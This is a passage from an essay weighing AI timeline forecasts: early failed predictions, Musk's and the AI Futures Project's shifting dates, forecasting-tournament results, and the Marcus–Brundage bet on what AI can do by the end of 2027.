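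Suppose a reader starts with a 20 percent chance of SAR in 2027, or odds of 1 to 4, and the report justifies doubling the odds. The chance becomes 33 percent. If the reader instead doubles the original odds once for each of four respected forecasters who raised their estimates after reading it, the odds become 16 to 4, or 80 percent, although both figures rest on the same report. The forecasters' reactions do add something, since they may have noticed strengths or flaws that the reader missed, but far less than four separate studies would.

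Patel's revision is more independent than most, though his evidence overlaps with everyone else's because his essay draws on OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of their own research. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. He changed his mind over three months, largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. METR's findings were also part of his case.

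Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters moved in the right direction but for a poor reason. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months, and nobody should have needed METR to confirm it. He also worries that some people now expect superintelligence in 2027, when it is only a possibility. The two criticisms are related, because forecasters who ignore gradual evidence are likely to overreact when a report presents it.

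### How much insiders' evidence should count

AI companies control most of the evidence about their own research, so outsiders have to judge whether a confident insider knows something they don't, is promoting the company, or both.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, suggests allowing six to eighteen months when company leaders predict something in six, a rule of thumb based on the previous 18 months. If the same rule held for longer forecasts, Amodei's January 2026 forecast of one to two years would become one to six years, ending in early 2032. This is a guess, since errors in six-month forecasts may not grow in proportion over several years, but it suggests adding a few years to leaders' dates rather than decades.

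People who work at leading AI companies also disagree. Legg and Erdil are both at Google DeepMind, but their predicted dates are more than a decade apart, partly because they use different thresholds.

Insiders' private evidence is strongest on AI research, which they see every day. An Anthropic researcher who says that Claude now does work that took a team last year has watched it happen, so outsiders should give that report considerable weight when forecasting SAR. The same researcher doesn't have this kind of direct evidence about the work of surgeons, judges or diplomats. When insiders predict that AI will soon surpass the best people in those fields too, they are relying on an argument about what automated research will achieve, which outsiders can judge nearly as well.

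## How earlier predictions turned out

Researchers have predicted human-level machines since the 1950s, and many of their dates have now passed. Those dates were all too early for a machine that could do everything people can do, since none exists yet. But in recent years, forecasts of when AI would pass a particular test have mostly been too late.

### Dates that came too early

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects such predictions, notes that no general-purpose machine could do this by 1985. In a 1958 paper listed in the University at Buffalo's *Philosophy of Computer Science*, Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took 39 years.

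Simon knew as much about AI as anyone alive, so lack of expertise doesn't explain the mistake. Open Philanthropy (2016) suggests that some early researchers expected to find out within years how people think, and then be able to build a machine that thought the same way. They could not know how much they had left to discover. People repeat the boldest predictions most often, which makes the field look more reckless than it was. Most of the computer scientists Donald Michie surveyed in the 1970s thought, correctly, that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014.

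Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The most common predictions put it 15 to 25 years away. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* adds that old and new predictions had much the same spread, apart from the very oldest, which is weak evidence that forecasters learned little from events.

Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions looked like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. One clue was that their public dataset did not divide people into experts and non-experts. So their data give no reason to ignore AI researchers' predictions. Forecasts of 2027 don't fit the 15-to-25-year pattern either, and they can soon be checked.

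#### Musk's forecasts

In 2022 Elon Musk expected AGI by 2029. Wadhwa and Marcus offered to bet against that prediction in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (2022). In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025.

Taken literally, the 2024 guess was that AI would be smarter than any individual human, and whether it came true depends on how the fields are weighted. At the end of 2025, AI would probably have had a higher average score than any person on written exams in a hundred subjects. But on Hendrycks and colleagues' battery of tests, GPT-5 scored 57 percent, far below a well-educated adult.

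In *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, Marcus understood Musk to mean AI that could do any intellectual work that any human can. This is close to the best-in-every-field threshold, and a single exception would refute the forecast. On this reading it clearly failed, because in June 2026, six months after the deadline, leading models still fell short of top mathematicians on First Proof. Musk's five-year guess, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's Worst Predictions and Broken Promises*, is about all humans working together with computers and doesn't come due until 2029.

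On 31 August 2026 Musk predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to do "anything digital" at a superhuman level. The Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* (2026) notes that this excludes manual work. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage, and most of the media*, argues that Musk had quietly pushed his earlier date from 2025 to 2027. That criticism is fair if the earlier forecast meant AI that was best in every field. If it meant AI smarter than any individual human, the new forecast is much harder to fulfil, because AI would have to surpass people at every kind of digital work.

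Musk pushed his date back by 24 months in the 28 months between his two forecasts. Marcus offered him a million-dollar bet both times and got no reply. This record is a good reason to disregard Musk's confidence, but a much weaker reason to think that AI won't reach the threshold in 2027, because other forecasters have given similar dates for their own reasons.

#### Scorecards

As of August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed five prominent predictions as settled, and only one had come true. The correct prediction was that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which a single exam could test. The four that failed were much broader, and included Musk's forecast for 2025, Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

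The site chooses the loudest predictions, so one in five probably understates the success rate of AI forecasts in general. Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* did somewhat better. Lee reports that of the report's previous ten predictions, two came true, five partly came true and three failed. The report counts a prediction as fully right only if every condition in it was met.

### Dates that came too late

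The best evidence that forecasters underestimated AI comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* checks their forecasts on the first 38 questions with known answers. The table gives the probability each group assigned to results that AI later achieved.

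| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four results were not independent, because faster progress in language models would raise all four scores at once. The superforecasters therefore made something more like one large mistake than four separate ones, though even a single event with a probability of 2.3 percent is a surprise. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would occur, and the experts' forecasts would imply about 1 in 500.

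The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. So these forecasters did not underestimate technology in general, and readers cannot correct their forecasts by assuming that they did.

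Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but there was still no sign that it beat the trend rule. This somewhat supports the straight-line forecasts of AI, although the rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

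In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, two sceptical researchers, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, listed seven milestones and offered to bet at even odds that no more than one would occur before 2026. The list included 90 percent on MATH, Olympiad gold, a robot that could reliably do the dishes, and very safe self-driving Teslas. By early 2025, traders in Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* put their chance of winning at 8 percent. AI reached the MATH and Olympiad milestones in time, neither of which required physical action. On an ordinary reading of the terms, that was enough for Barnett and Besiroglu to lose the bet.

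### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described how a fictional company, OpenBrain, might go from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027. They chose 2027 because they thought it the most likely single year, which is not the same as the median. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving before 2027, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029 and 45 percent later or never. The most likely year would be 2027, but the median would be 2029. Kokotajlo's own median was 2028 when the scenario came out, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested treating the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a one in five chance that events go at least that fast.

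The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* shows how two members' median forecasts for AGI, by which they mean roughly TED-AI, have changed over time. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half reported in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
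| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In early 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had moved his prediction later. They exaggerated the change by comparing the scenario's most likely year with a newer median, but his median had moved later by more than two years. AI was advancing more slowly than in the scenario. The project's December 2025 model also put full automation of programming three to five years later than its old one, largely because of a lower estimate of how much AI would help researchers before then.

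The dates moved earlier again in April. New METR results led Kokotajlo to lower his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that second change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Claude Opus 4.6 gave him some evidence, but how far to lower the requirement was a matter of judgment.

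The project also graded the scenario itself. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario had AI scoring 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5 percent. OpenAI's yearly revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put overall progress at 70 to 90 percent of the predicted pace, and AI's help to researchers was among the measures furthest behind. After METR reported on Anthropic, they calculated that AI's contribution to progress was five months ahead of the scenario.

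Eli Lifland's forecasts changed the most. In August 2026, his median forecast for an automated coder was January 2030, and he gave a 10 percent chance that it would come after October 2070 or never. Less than three months later, he and his colleagues thought a superhuman AI researcher, which is harder to build, would likely arrive in 2027.

#### Responsive or unreliable?

Forecasters should change their minds when they get new evidence, but there is a limit to how much a well-calibrated forecaster's probabilities should move. If the first probability is $p$, the squares of all the later changes should add up, on average, to

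$$p(1-p),$$

counting the final change to 0 or 1 when the answer becomes known. Suppose someone gives TED-AI a 45 percent chance of arriving before 2028, lowers it to 20 percent and then raises it to 60 percent. These numbers are invented, but they move in roughly the way Kokotajlo's medians did. The limit is 0.45 × 0.55, or about 0.25. The two revisions already use up 0.22, and the final change will add at least 0.16. One forecast can exceed the average through bad luck, but a forecaster who did this on question after question would be overreacting to news.

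Lifland's earlier record suggests the opposite fault, revising too little each time. His median forecast moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, by 29 years in total. A forecaster who can expect to revise in the same direction again should make that change immediately.

The project's members deserve credit for publishing their reasons and grading themselves, which few forecasters do. They revised their forecasts in response to real evidence, but the swings show that their method can't determine the date to within a few years, because a single report or changed assumption can move the estimate that far. Lifland's very wide range in August expressed this uncertainty better than any of the medians did.

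### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by then, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

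At those odds, Brundage needs about a 91 percent chance of winning to break even. Forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17 percent chance in January 2025. Both men promised to donate their own stake whoever wins, so the outcome decides only who chooses the charities. The odds may therefore overstate how sure Brundage was.

A panel of judges will decide, and may take months. One system doesn't have to do all the tasks, though ten completely separate systems would not count. The judges will ask whether each task is feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. The table gives the most relevant evidence so far and a rough assessment of each task.

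| Task | Evidence by December 2026 | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists | GPT-5 got 4 out of 10 for visual processing in 2025; newer models are probably better | Unclear |
| Answer questions about a new novel's plot and characters | In January 2025 Metaculus forecasters gave this a 99% chance before 2030 | Probably feasible |
| Write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts | Chatbots got 14% of questions about voting wrong in October | Unclear |
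| Master almost any new video game within hours | Leading models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in the spring | Not shown |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Software can check citations against a database | Probably feasible |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program, but maintainers would reject about half of a leading model's changes | Partly shown |
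| Write a Pulitzer-calibre book | No recognised example | Not shown |
| Write an Oscar-calibre screenplay | No recognised example | Not shown |
| Make a Nobel-calibre discovery with little human help | OpenAI's October proofs, mostly from a single prompt | Arguable |
| Turn published proofs into a form a computer can check | 42% of OpenAI's October papers came with complete Lean proofs | Probably close |

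On 2 September 2026 Marcus said AI had solved "approximately zero" of the tasks. The autumn's proofs came after that and affect the last two tasks. For the discovery task, the judges will have to decide whether mathematics counts, since it has no Nobel Prize. The Navier-Stokes proof, at about $6.5 million, might also be too expensive to qualify, but the October proofs cost far less. For the last task, AI has to convert all 20 proofs in a test set drawn from different areas of mathematics.

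Brundage can lose two tasks and still win. If the judges reject the book and the screenplay, AI has to succeed at all of the other eight. Even if it has a 90 percent chance on each, and the tasks are independent, its chance of succeeding at all eight is only about 43 percent. The wording also helps Marcus, because terms such as "reliably" and "almost any" mean that one impressive success isn't enough.

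Marcus and Brundage agree that success on eight of the tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence. It would not show that AI had crossed the best-in-every-field threshold, since a novel can deserve a Pulitzer Prize without being better than anything a living author could write. Brundage could also lose the bet in a year when AI takes over AI research, because none of the tasks directly tests the ability to do that research.

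### Why success on benchmarks doesn't fix the date

Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would pass these tests, and they may also have overestimated how much general ability the tests required, as people had earlier done with chess. For example, someone told in 2022 that AI would reach Olympiad gold in 2025 might reasonably have assumed that the same AI could remember yesterday's conversation. The first error is a reason to expect AI to surpass people at everything sooner, and the second is a reason to expect it later, but nobody knows which error is larger.

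The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy on the tournament's short-run questions and their beliefs about catastrophic risks by 2100, so identifying the most accurate forecasters would not have shown which long-run view to trust. Some of the tournament's 2030 questions are more relevant here. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance, and experts 9 percent, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters' misses on benchmarks suggest that 1 percent was too low, but can't show what the right number was.

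Because nobody has crossed the threshold, sceptics can also build up a perfect record without any skill. Anyone who has said every January since 1965 that AI would not surpass people at everything that year has been right 62 times in a row, assuming that the last weeks of 2026 bring no surprise. A standard formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened in $n$ attempts, Laplace's rule of succession, gives

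$$\frac{1}{n+2} = \frac{1}{64},$$

or about 1.6 percent for 2027. The formula treats 1970 and 2026 as equally good attempts, although no computer in 1970 could hold a conversation, let alone prove the Riemann hypothesis. To justify a higher number, a forecaster needs evidence about what has changed in the machines, and a count of past failures doesn't contain any.
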